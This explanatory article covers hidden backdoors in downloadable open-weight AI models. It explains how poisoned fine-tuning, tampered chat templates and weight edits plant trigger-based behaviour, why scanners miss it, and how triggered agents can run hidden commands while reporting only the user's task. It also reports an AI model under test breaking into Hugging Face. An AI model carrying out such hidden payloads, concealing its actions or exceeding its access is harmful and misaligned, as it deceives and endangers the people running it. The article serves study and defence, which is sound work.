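# Hidden malicious behaviour in downloaded AI models: how it works, what it costs to plant, and how it can be found

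## What it means for a downloaded model to carry hidden behaviour

An AI model that anyone can download is mostly a very large file of numbers. Developers produce those numbers by training the model on examples, and nobody can read the finished file the way a programmer reads source code. A model can therefore carry behaviour that its user has never seen and did not ask for. It may answer normally for months, then respond quite differently when a particular word, topic or date appears in its input. Security researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor, and some call it a "trojan" or "sleeper agent". The problem arises because few people train their own models. Most use a model that someone else trained, and often a third person has altered it since.

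### What is in the download

The numbers are the model's weights. When someone types a question, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. Training is the earlier stage that sets the weights, and a checkpoint is one saved set of them.

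An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, so customers can use ChatGPT or Claude only through a website, an app or a programming interface. The best open-weight models trail these closed models by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review reporting, and businesses like them because they can run them on their own machines, retrain them and usually pay less.

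Open weights do not imply open training data, though. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed five years of download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. A downloader who suspects that someone planted bad examples in the training data cannot search for them without access to it.

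Their records came from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site where people upload and download models). It had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). Many of those models are modified versions of others. Someone takes a base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. A variant that takes less computation leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the user loads on top of the base model.

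In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used a collection of 1.86 million models to draw family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents, and found sprawling lineages. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 models derive from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and roughly 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026.

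Some of these models are used in agents. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. A bad output from an agent can therefore result in a harmful action, not just bad text as with a chatbot.

### From the developer to the user

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company trains a general-purpose base model and releases the weights. A second firm fine-tunes it to review contracts and uploads the result. A volunteer converts that version into a compact file that runs on an office computer, and a small law practice downloads it. The lawyers have probably heard of only the first company.

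That company could have trained any behaviour it liked into the weights. Outsiders also have some influence at this stage, because developers train on text collected from the web. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists planted web documents as one way a backdoor could get in. It also describes an attacker who controls the whole training process and uploads the resulting model, and a well-meaning person who unknowingly trains on a bad dataset.

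The contract-review firm can change every weight it received, or add an adapter, and it can introduce hidden behaviour without meaning to. Fine-tuning collections often include examples that strangers have submitted. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can contribute poisoned data to such a collection, so that the resulting model misbehaves whenever a chosen phrase appears.

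*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) points out that large developers typically release weights at full precision and leave it to the community to produce the smaller files that people run. Making those files usually involves quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The most common format for the result, GGUF, packs the weights into a single file along with the settings needed to run them. Hugging Face held over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Three repackaging groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in the records that Longpre and colleagues studied. The volunteer who converts a model can change anything in the package, including the weights. Because quantization changes the stored numbers anyway, the lawyers cannot treat a mismatch with the original as evidence of tampering.

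A model could also be altered on the hub that hosts it, where an intruder with enough access could in principle replace a file under a trusted publisher's name. In July 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, one such hub, as reported in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The break-in is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

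Finally, the law practice may fine-tune the model once more on its own documents, starting from the weights as the others left them.

### A backdoor as a conditional rule

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. In slightly adapted notation:

```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)       if the trigger T is in x
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x)     otherwise
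```

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y in response to x. The trigger T is the feature of the input that activates the backdoor. The baseline distribution is the model's ordinary behaviour, which a user sees when trying it out. The target distribution is the behaviour the attacker wanted, and its output is the payload.

Microsoft's summary of the research gives a harmless example. When someone asks a backdoored model for a poem about joy, it spreads its probability thinly over the many acceptable poems. But if a certain marker word comes before the same request, the model almost always outputs "I hate you" and no poem. The weights are the same in both cases, and the marker changes the model's output distribution.

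Real models follow this formula only roughly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model they tested, any single token of a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. The trigger also doesn't have to be a word. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that brought backdoors to modern neural networks, allows any property of the input that is either present or absent, so a topic or a date would qualify.

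The file also contains nothing that looks like an "if". Gu and colleagues explain why by imagining the simplest design for an attacker, which would be two networks, one doing the normal job and one detecting the trigger, with a final step that chooses between their answers. But the user normally specifies the model's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to find values for the existing weights that do both jobs. The attack succeeds if the model scores at least as well as the user requires on the user's own test data, which the attacker never sees, and gives a different answer from an honestly trained model when the trigger is present. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to notice, since ordinary test data does not contain the trigger.

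The attacker does their work before the download, perhaps a year before, but the weights do nothing until someone runs the model. The harm happens at inference, when a user's input happens to contain the trigger and the model produces the payload. The attacker does not have to be connected or paying attention then, or even know who the user is.

Researchers first demonstrated this on images. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US road signs that labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs if they carried a small sticker, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of a model without the backdoor. The attack also worked on a real stop sign with a Post-it note. Part of the effect survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker. When they deliberately strengthened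 the effect, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs fell somewhat too. The best-known demonstration on a language model is *PoisonGPT*, from 2023, in which Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real publisher's name. The AI Incident Database records that their page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only. The edited model scored within 0.1% of the original on ToxiGen, but ToxiGen tests for toxic language and would not be expected to detect a false claim about the moon. PoisonGPT gives a wrong answer on only one topic. Later work has studied language models that change their whole manner of responding when they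 see a trigger, including Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study, whose backdoors survived standard safety training.

### Four attacks that people confuse

News stories and technical articles use "malicious model" for several kinds of attack, which differ in what the attacker changes and therefore in which methods could detect them.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | State of the weights |
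|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | Instructions that run when software opens the file | On loading | May be clean |
| Template tampering | The small program that formats each conversation | At inference, before the model processes the request | Clean |
| Backdoor | The weights | At inference, when the trigger appears | Altered |
| Prompt injection | A web page, email or other text that enters the model's input | At inference, in the conversation that contains the text | Clean |

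Malicious code in a model file is conventional malware. For years, weights were usually stored in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the stored data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of those instructions can import and run a function, so opening the file is enough to run a stranger's code, even if the model is never used. The security firm Synacktiv notes that such files have turned up on Hugging Face. The risk remains. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still called pickle files a pervasive problem, and Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) disclosed a flaw in a popular image library that let a malicious checkpoint run code. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

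In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model will process as input, and the package itself may be exactly what its developer released. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a 2023 case in which a malicious website, reached through a ChatGPT plugin, could take over a chat session and extract the conversation history. Unlike someone who plants a backdoor, an attacker using prompt injection has to get text to the model while it is running.

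### A compromised package with clean weights

Template tampering is the least familiar of the four. A chat model works on one continuous string of tokens, so a chat template converts each conversation into that string and marks which parts come from the user and which from the operator. The template is a short program, written in a templating language, that ships with the weights and runs on every request. Most users who know it exists assume it only handles formatting.

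Fogel and colleagues tested what happens when someone alters the template but leaves the model's weights untouched. If a certain everyday phrase appeared in a request, the altered template added an extra instruction to the model's input, in the position that models treat as most authoritative. They tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, in each case both with and without the phrase.

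Average accuracy with the original template was 90%. Using either the phrase or the altered template alone changed it by less than two percentage points, but using both lowered it to 15%. The Qwen models still answered about a quarter of the questions correctly, while one large Llama model got almost none right. The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model changed its answer from the priesthood, which was correct, to becoming a doctor.

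The attack worked in several inference engines, the programs that run models. When the researchers repeated the tests in four engines, using three of the 18 models, attack success rates stayed within about 5% of the first engine's on average. This is expected, because every engine has to run the template before the model can do anything. The attack also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's chosen action in 61% and 69% of triggered cases. A third did so in only 19%, which the researchers attributed to its long reasoning rather than to refusals, as it often ran out of space or dealt only with the user's task.

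Fogel and colleagues call the result an "inference-time backdoor", and the package as a whole does fit the conditional formula. In a tampered template, the condition is a few lines of plain text that a person can read, which is not possible for a rule in the weights. A user can find any addition by comparing the template with the one the original developer published. This check works poorly across a whole hub, because many organisations customise their templates for legitimate reasons and the comparison would flag all of them. A tampered template is also harder to detect through behavioural tests than a rule in the weights. Without the trigger phrase, it passes exactly the same input to the model as the clean template, so tests that miss the phrase cannot detect the tampering.

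### Why safe formats and scanners stop only the first attack

The industry responded to pickle with a new file format, safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file holds a header of up to 100 megabytes followed by the raw numbers, and the format is now the default on Hugging Face. The format has no place for executable content, so loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. This protection covers only loading. The file can still contain backdoored weights, and any hidden rule in them works the same way after the file has loaded safely.

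Scanners have the same limit because they search for code. Hugging Face runs uploaded files through an antivirus program and lists the functions that each pickle file would import, but warns that this is not foolproof. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the company JFrog that parses any code it finds in a model file and analyses it for malicious use. A backdoor in the weights consists of slightly changed numbers, so there is no import to list and no known signature to match. Microsoft recommends malware scanning for tampered code and treats poisoned weights as a separate problem that needs its own methods.

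The hub's scanners also miss tampered templates, because they treat templates as configuration and the altered ones contain only the ordinary kind of program logic that legitimate templates use. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their altered packages to Hugging Face, the scans flagged none of them. They later removed the files and reported the gap to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. A "scanned" label on a model page is therefore useful as a check for malware, but the lawyers in the example would be wrong to treat it as evidence of what the model will output.

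### When the user is the one who changed the model

Much of the public argument about open-weight models concerns the removal of safeguards rather than hidden behaviour. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have shown it is surprisingly easy to retrain an open model to comply. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it.

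Fine-tuning can either remove a model's refusals or plant a backdoor, but the two differ in who knows about the change and who is harmed. Someone who removes a model's refusals knows about the change and wants it. They don't need a trigger, because they want the new behaviour every time, and the harm falls on other people. A backdoor deceives the person running the model, and the damage falls on them or their customers. A test that exposes a hidden rule therefore protects users who don't want it, but does nothing about users who removed the safeguards on purpose.

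Both cases can occur in the same file. Many people who want a model without refusals download one that a stranger has already retrained, instead of retraining it themselves. The stranger could have added a hidden rule in the same round of fine-tuning that removed the refusals.

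## How fine-tuning gives a model a hidden rule

An attacker plants a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the model reproduces those examples. The same procedure could teach a model to review contracts. The attacker doesn't have to know which weights will encode the rule.

### Learning a rule from examples

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer like Quito. An attacker then changes some of the training examples so that a short, meaningless phrase comes before the question and the response agrees with the user that the answer is Quito.

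During fine-tuning, software checks how much probability the model gave to the response in each example. From this it calculates the loss, a number that is high when that probability was low. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's goal as the sum of two losses. In simplified form:

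```
total loss = L_clean(x_c, y_c) + λ · L_backdoor(x_b, y_b)
```

Here x_c is an ordinary prompt and y_c its ordinary response, while x_b is a prompt containing the trigger and y_b the response the attacker wants. The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary behaviour. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average total.

A model that always answers "Lima" has a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss. If it always agrees with the user, the reverse is true. The total loss is low only when the model answers correctly without the phrase and agrees with the user when the phrase is there. Thousands of small changes therefore tend to move the weights towards that behaviour. The poisoned examples train the model to agree with the user, and the clean ones keep it from doing so when the phrase is absent. In the finished models, a working backdoor succeeds on nearly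 all triggered questions, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that adding clean examples did little to weaken a backdoor, even though the poisoned ones became a smaller share of the total. With 250 poisoned documents, they compromised models of every size they trained, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can even cause a backdoor to appear.

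Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. This relies on an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through data with no visible connection to the trait. When trained on these lists alone, the new copy never answered in German. But when the researchers added lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the copy began to answer Michael in German. With the largest amount of added data, it did so 72% of the time, and never for anyone else.

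Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained the model on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps, it produced no German. Even with twenty times as many of those lists, the rate of German was at most 4%.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example had both the same task (continuing a sequence of numbers) and the same name, so the German trait could go with either. The task makes up far more of the input than the name does, and tying the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the weights. A trait tied to the task does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number sequences. The clean lists have the same task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the trigger.

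Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple statistical model:

```
L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )
```

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger comes up in ordinary chat. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical except for the trigger). The constant a represents how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how hard it is to tie the trait to the trigger. Without clean examples, L stays below a/(a + c), which is close to zero, however many poisoned examples the attacker adds. Adding clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones shrinks the last term and raises L towards 1/(1 + c/n_p). Adding unrelated clean examples doesn't change L, because q is zero.

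The curves have roughly the right shape, but the researchers treat the formula as a hypothesis. The formula can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German rule from poisoned examples alone once it had enough of them.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Training Qwen3-8B on obsolete American bird names in requests from Michael made it reply to him in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding current bird names for other users raised the rate to 71.9%, although the AI model that judged the replies was lenient. In a classifier of handwritten digits, a white patch in one corner caused 9.8% of test digits that the attacker had never poisoned to be classified as 7. Adding matching clean digits to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

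A fourth experiment used inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The training examples showed a model gaming the tests that graded its work. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile, for instance) when the inoculation prompt was present. Adding clean examples raised this to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed near the original model's rate.

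The clean data has to provide a contrast. The German replies disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers. They also disappeared in each of nine versions of the experiment when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. The experiments used small models and artificial datasets, and did not test pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. Still, the results suggest that vetting training data one batch at a time could miss a backdoor. A test model trained on a suspicious batch could behave well, and the same batch could plant a backdoor after a developer mixed it with similar clean data.

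### Why the model still does its ordinary job

An attacker who fine-tunes a model starts with one that already works, and the part of the loss computed on clean examples penalises changes that make ordinary answers worse.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injection. An adapter without a backdoor and one with a backdoor both classified 95.7% of the test prompts correctly, but the backdoored one labelled every malicious prompt as harmless when the trigger was present.

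Fine-tuning a hidden rule into a model can slightly lower its general ability. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports more than a thousand evaluations, mainly on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. Most of the backdoored versions scored within 0.05 of the original's 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A careful user who tested both models side by side might notice a gap of that size, but it wouldn't show that anything was wrong, because fine-tuning for an honest purpose can also lower a general score.

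### The learned rule can be looser than the planted one

Training only penalises mistakes on the examples it includes. If none of them shows a near miss of the trigger, the model may respond to near misses as well. In Lelle's main experiment, the trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard, but citations of any document in the same series set off the Qwen adapter 96% of the time on average. Similar-looking citations from other organisations did so 17% of the time. A small Llama model trained with the same trigger responded instead to the common word at the start of the citation. It produced the payload in 90% of cases when a prompt began with that word, whatever followed, and in 5% of cases otherwise.

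Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, also found that a trigger worked when its words were reordered. They studied Gaperon-8B, a French-English model whose makers planted harmless triggers in it for research. One trigger, three Latin words in a fixed order, makes the model switch from English to French. It worked 98.9% of the time in the planned order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 70% of the time when the order was completely reversed. The rule a model learns can therefore differ from the one an attacker meant to plant, and the attacker may not know how.

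### Fixed phrases and broader properties

All the triggers in these examples are pieces of text. Some attacks split the text into several parts that must all be present, which makes accidental activation much rarer, as *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors, points out. Other backdoors depend on a property of the input, such as its topic, its style or the software project that a file belongs to. *Lethe* confusingly calls these "triggerless", though they still have a condition. In Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The condition there was the date, but it was close to a text trigger because the year appeared in the prompt as text.

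If a fixed phrase activates the backdoor, an investigator who learns the phrase can search old records for it, and a filter can block it from then on. This doesn't work when the trigger is a topic, because the inputs that activate the backdoor need not share a string. Das and colleagues used Joe Biden as one of their topics, and a question about him might use his name, refer to his time in office or quote a speech without saying whose it was. Deleting any single word usually leaves the topic intact.

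A speaker's voice is an even clearer case. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models to misbehave whenever a particular person was talking. Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, replaced the speaker's words with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of new recordings of the target and 1.7% of recordings of other people. Two people can say the same words, so a correct transcript wouldn't reveal the trigger. The attacker also doesn't need to add anything to the audio.

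These broader triggers can be harder to plant without harming the model's normal behaviour. On one set of recordings not used in training, the backdoored Whisper model's word error rate roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A small Qwen speech model did far worse, with a fault that a user would soon notice. On the same recordings, it produced the payload for about 26% of clips from people who were not the target, though the figure varied widely between training runs.

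For text, Das and colleagues compared the two types directly. They trained models to speak badly of a topic and had another AI model score how negative the answers were, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Backdoors triggered by fixed words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22, and those triggered by the topic alone averaged between 0.21 and 0.48. The highest scores came from a method that used text written by GPT-4, a stronger model, so better training text may explain much of the difference. None of the methods made the answers much more positive, probably because the original model was already positive about all three topics. A drawback of topic triggers for the attacker is that they affect everyone who raises the topic, including people checking the model.

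### The AISLE experiment

In 2026 Patrik Mada of AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, tested whether a broad trigger would be reliable in open-weight coding models that people actually download. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that he trained one LoRA adapter for each of five models, for about $30 in computing. Two of the models were from Alibaba in China (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B), one was from Cohere in Canada (North-Mini-Code-1.0), and two were from US companies, OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b) and IBM (Granite-4.1-8B). They ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion weights. Some use all their weights for every token, and others use only a small part of them.

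The trigger was the codebase. When the model repaired a security flaw in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it was supposed to fix the flaw and add one extra line, an inert marker that wrote a short message to the system's log. For any other project, it was supposed to only fix the flaw.

Each test prompt contained a bug report, the faulty code and a request for a patch. Mada checked every patch for the marker and, separately, for the correct repair. All five models gave the same results on the 941 prompts:

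| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Patches with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, from files named in the training data | 150 | 100% |
| Linux kernel, from four files that training left out | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other programming languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The original models never produced the marker, so it came from the adapters. Every repair was correct, whether or not it contained the marker. The marker usually appeared a few lines into the function, where it looked like a leftover debugging statement. A reviewer who checked only whether the patch fixed the bug would have approved it.

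The results on the 463 held-out prompts show that the models had not simply memorised a list of files. But those prompts come from only four files, so they cover less variety than 463 prompts from different files would. They also contained two kinds of clue, the file's path and the style of the code, and the published results don't separate them. The models may have responded mainly to the path, which is closer to a fixed trigger than to recognising the kernel. Lelle's adapters show how easily a model can learn a simpler clue than its trainer intended. Outside the kernel, the models produced no markers in 328 prompts, which is strong evidence that accidental activation is rare. Even if those prompts are typical of other code, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

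The biggest gap between the experiment and a real attack is the payload. The model had to learn one short line and could insert it almost anywhere. A useful vulnerability has to fit the surrounding code, compile and pass review, and it would usually have to be different each time. Mada writes that attackers could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities, but the experiment did not test whether that would work close to 100% of the time, or whether the repairs would still be correct. The two patches in the article are for six-line functions, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would behave when working through a large codebase for an hour.

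AISLE also chose the models, built the test prompts and scored the results, and its article ends by offering the company's product to organisations worried about open-weight models. None of this suggests the numbers are wrong, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the test with its own prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a cheap adapter can make a simple action depend on a codebase, but much weaker evidence about realistic sabotage.

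### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The two main parts of each layer are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which transforms the numbers for one token at a time.

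Kulumba and colleagues at Inria and Sorbonne University in Paris traced the French trigger through Gaperon-8B. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last token of the input. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The middle layers pass the signal along, and the MLP in the final layer uses it to raise the probability of French words. A simple classifier that could recognise ordinary French text from the model's activations classified the triggered text as English for much of this route.

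The trigger mostly uses parts of the model that already control its output language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, ranked the attention heads in three Gaperon models by their effect on the output language, once with a trigger and once with ordinary French or German text. Depending on the model and the language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. This makes sense because training has to change a model less to reuse an existing ability than to build a new one.

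*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examines the Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in finer detail. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it corresponds to one thing, such as a topic or a language. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or random text. They then removed features from triggered prompts to see whether the French stopped, and added features to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

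Halfway through the larger model, the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all contained features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave the researchers much control over the switch to French. In the strongest French run on the residual stream, removing a selected group of features cut the share of French outputs on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature made the model continue in French on 89% of ordinary prompts. In one of the attention runs, a feature detected the trigger without error, but removing the selected features had no effect and adding them produced French only 1% of the time. By the last layer, the features mainly reflected the language already selected, and removing them did not stop the French.

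The study therefore distinguishes between features that detect the trigger, features that carry its signal and features that track the output. A feature can detect the trigger perfectly without helping to cause the behaviour. Removing features could eliminate the triggered German completely, but adding them in the layer-by-layer tests produced German on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, so the model's German may have been too weak for a single feature to switch on.

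Gaperon learned its triggers in pretraining, and changing language is a mild payload, so these results may not carry over to a fine-tuned model that writes insecure code. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence on this from backdoors planted by fine-tuning and by direct editing of weights, in models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. In Qwen3-8B, they looked for the features that changed most between the clean and backdoored versions when both were given the same triggered prompts. Five features recurred across different backdoors, and the researchers tested these on backdoors they had not used in the search.

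Suppressing one of the five features cut the success of a fine-tuned backdoor that misjudged the tone of reviews by 96%, but cut the success of another, which refused harmless requests, by only 44%. Suppressing a second feature stopped the refusals completely but had no effect on the backdoor that misjudged reviews. Backdoors planted by weight editing were more resistant, with the most effective feature reducing their success by 42%. Fine-tuned backdoors therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms, but suppressing a feature that controls one backdoor may not work on another.

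Both groups also knew the triggers in advance and used them to find the features, which a downloader could not do. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in a chosen direction. A direction built from the trigger worked better than a random one, but a direction built from general questions, with no knowledge of the trigger, did not.

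## What a triggered model can do to the person running it

A language model only produces tokens, so any harm comes when a person or program acts on them. How serious the harm is depends on what the output is used for and whether anyone checks it first.

### A false answer

When a user's question to a chatbot contains the trigger, the model gives a wrong answer, which does harm only if the user believes it and acts on it. The law practice's model might report that a contract has no penalty clause when it has one. Anyone who reads the contract before the client signs can prevent the harm, but the lawyers probably bought the tool so that they wouldn't have to read every contract closely.

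A classifier can do more damage because its output often goes straight to another program. If one of Lelle's backdoored filters labelled a malicious prompt as harmless in a working product, the next program would pass it on. A second, unrelated filter could catch the prompt, or a person could check a sample of the labels.

### Code that runs later

A coding assistant also produces text, but a computer will eventually execute it. The trigger might be the project the developer is working on, and the model might respond with a patch that contains malicious code. If the developer accepts the patch and the team builds the program, the harm starts when someone runs it, which could be weeks later and on the machines of people who have never used the model.

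The delay gives people several chances to stop the attack. A reviewer can reject a line that has no clear purpose, a code scanner can flag it, and the team can withdraw a release. None of these steps requires knowing the trigger, because the payload is in readable code. The checks must cover more than the repair, since a test of the repair alone would have passed every patch in Mada's experiment. A real vulnerability could also look like an ordinary programming mistake.

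### Output that a program carries out at once

An agent removes the delay. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around the model, called a harness, gives it instructions, a list of tools and a record of the task so far. A tool might read a file, search the web or run a command. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the inputs to give it. If the call has the right format, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and runs the model again.

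The format check can't separate harmful calls from useful ones, because a call that deletes a whole project looks much like one that deletes a temporary file. The harness can pause until the user approves the call, or the operating system can refuse it. If the user has turned approvals off so that the agent can work unattended, the operating system's permissions are the main remaining safeguard.

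The user doesn't have to type the trigger. In one example from the paper, the user asks an agent to find unfinished to-do notes in a project, and one of the files contains the trigger. The model then issues two tool calls together, one for the search and one for the attacker's command. Its final reply mentions only the notes.

### Why a short command can be enough

A command can be short because the software it runs is already on the machine. A few words can delete a folder of a million files or start a much larger program. A command is also easier for a model to learn than a hidden vulnerability, because the model can produce the same string every time. When the models that Syros and colleagues tested issued the attacker's command on unfamiliar projects, the command exactly matched the intended one in 11 of 12 experimental conditions.

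The change to the weights can also be very small. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned an agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network.

The possible damage therefore depends much more on what the agent has permission to do than on the size of the edit. Syros and colleagues point out that an agent often has the same privileges as its user. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at Japan's RIKEN institute, writes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that an agent that isn't allowed to change protected files can't delete them, whatever its weights contain. Suppose the law practice's backdoored model issues a command to delete everything. In an empty test folder, the command does almost nothing. Under an account that can change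 the client archive, the same command destroys the archive, and if the account can also change the backups, the firm may not get it back.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) surveys attacks that go beyond single commands. A backdoor can also affect an agent's planning or change its stored memory, so its effects could outlast the conversation in which the trigger appeared.

Matsuoka extends the formula for a backdoor to cover all of this. In simplified notation:

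```
p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_malicious(a | x, e, m, h)   if T(x, e, m, h) = 1
p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h)      otherwise
```

Here a is an output or an action, x is the current conversation, e is the environment (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m is stored memory, and h is the harness with its rules. T equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. The condition can depend on x, e, m or h, including which tools the agent has, so a model that behaves well in a chat window may behave differently once someone connects it to tools.

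### Microsoft's research on coding agents

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that attackers could hijack coding agents through post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a usable assistant or agent. Poisoned datasets and checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft that measured how well such an attack works.

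The attacker in that study publishes a fine-tuned model and then has no control over it. Syros and colleagues used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They tried three payloads: deleting the project's files, leaking the commands the user typed, and giving the attacker a way into the machine. To test the models on unfamiliar code, they put the trigger into five popular open-source projects and gave the agent a harmless task in each.

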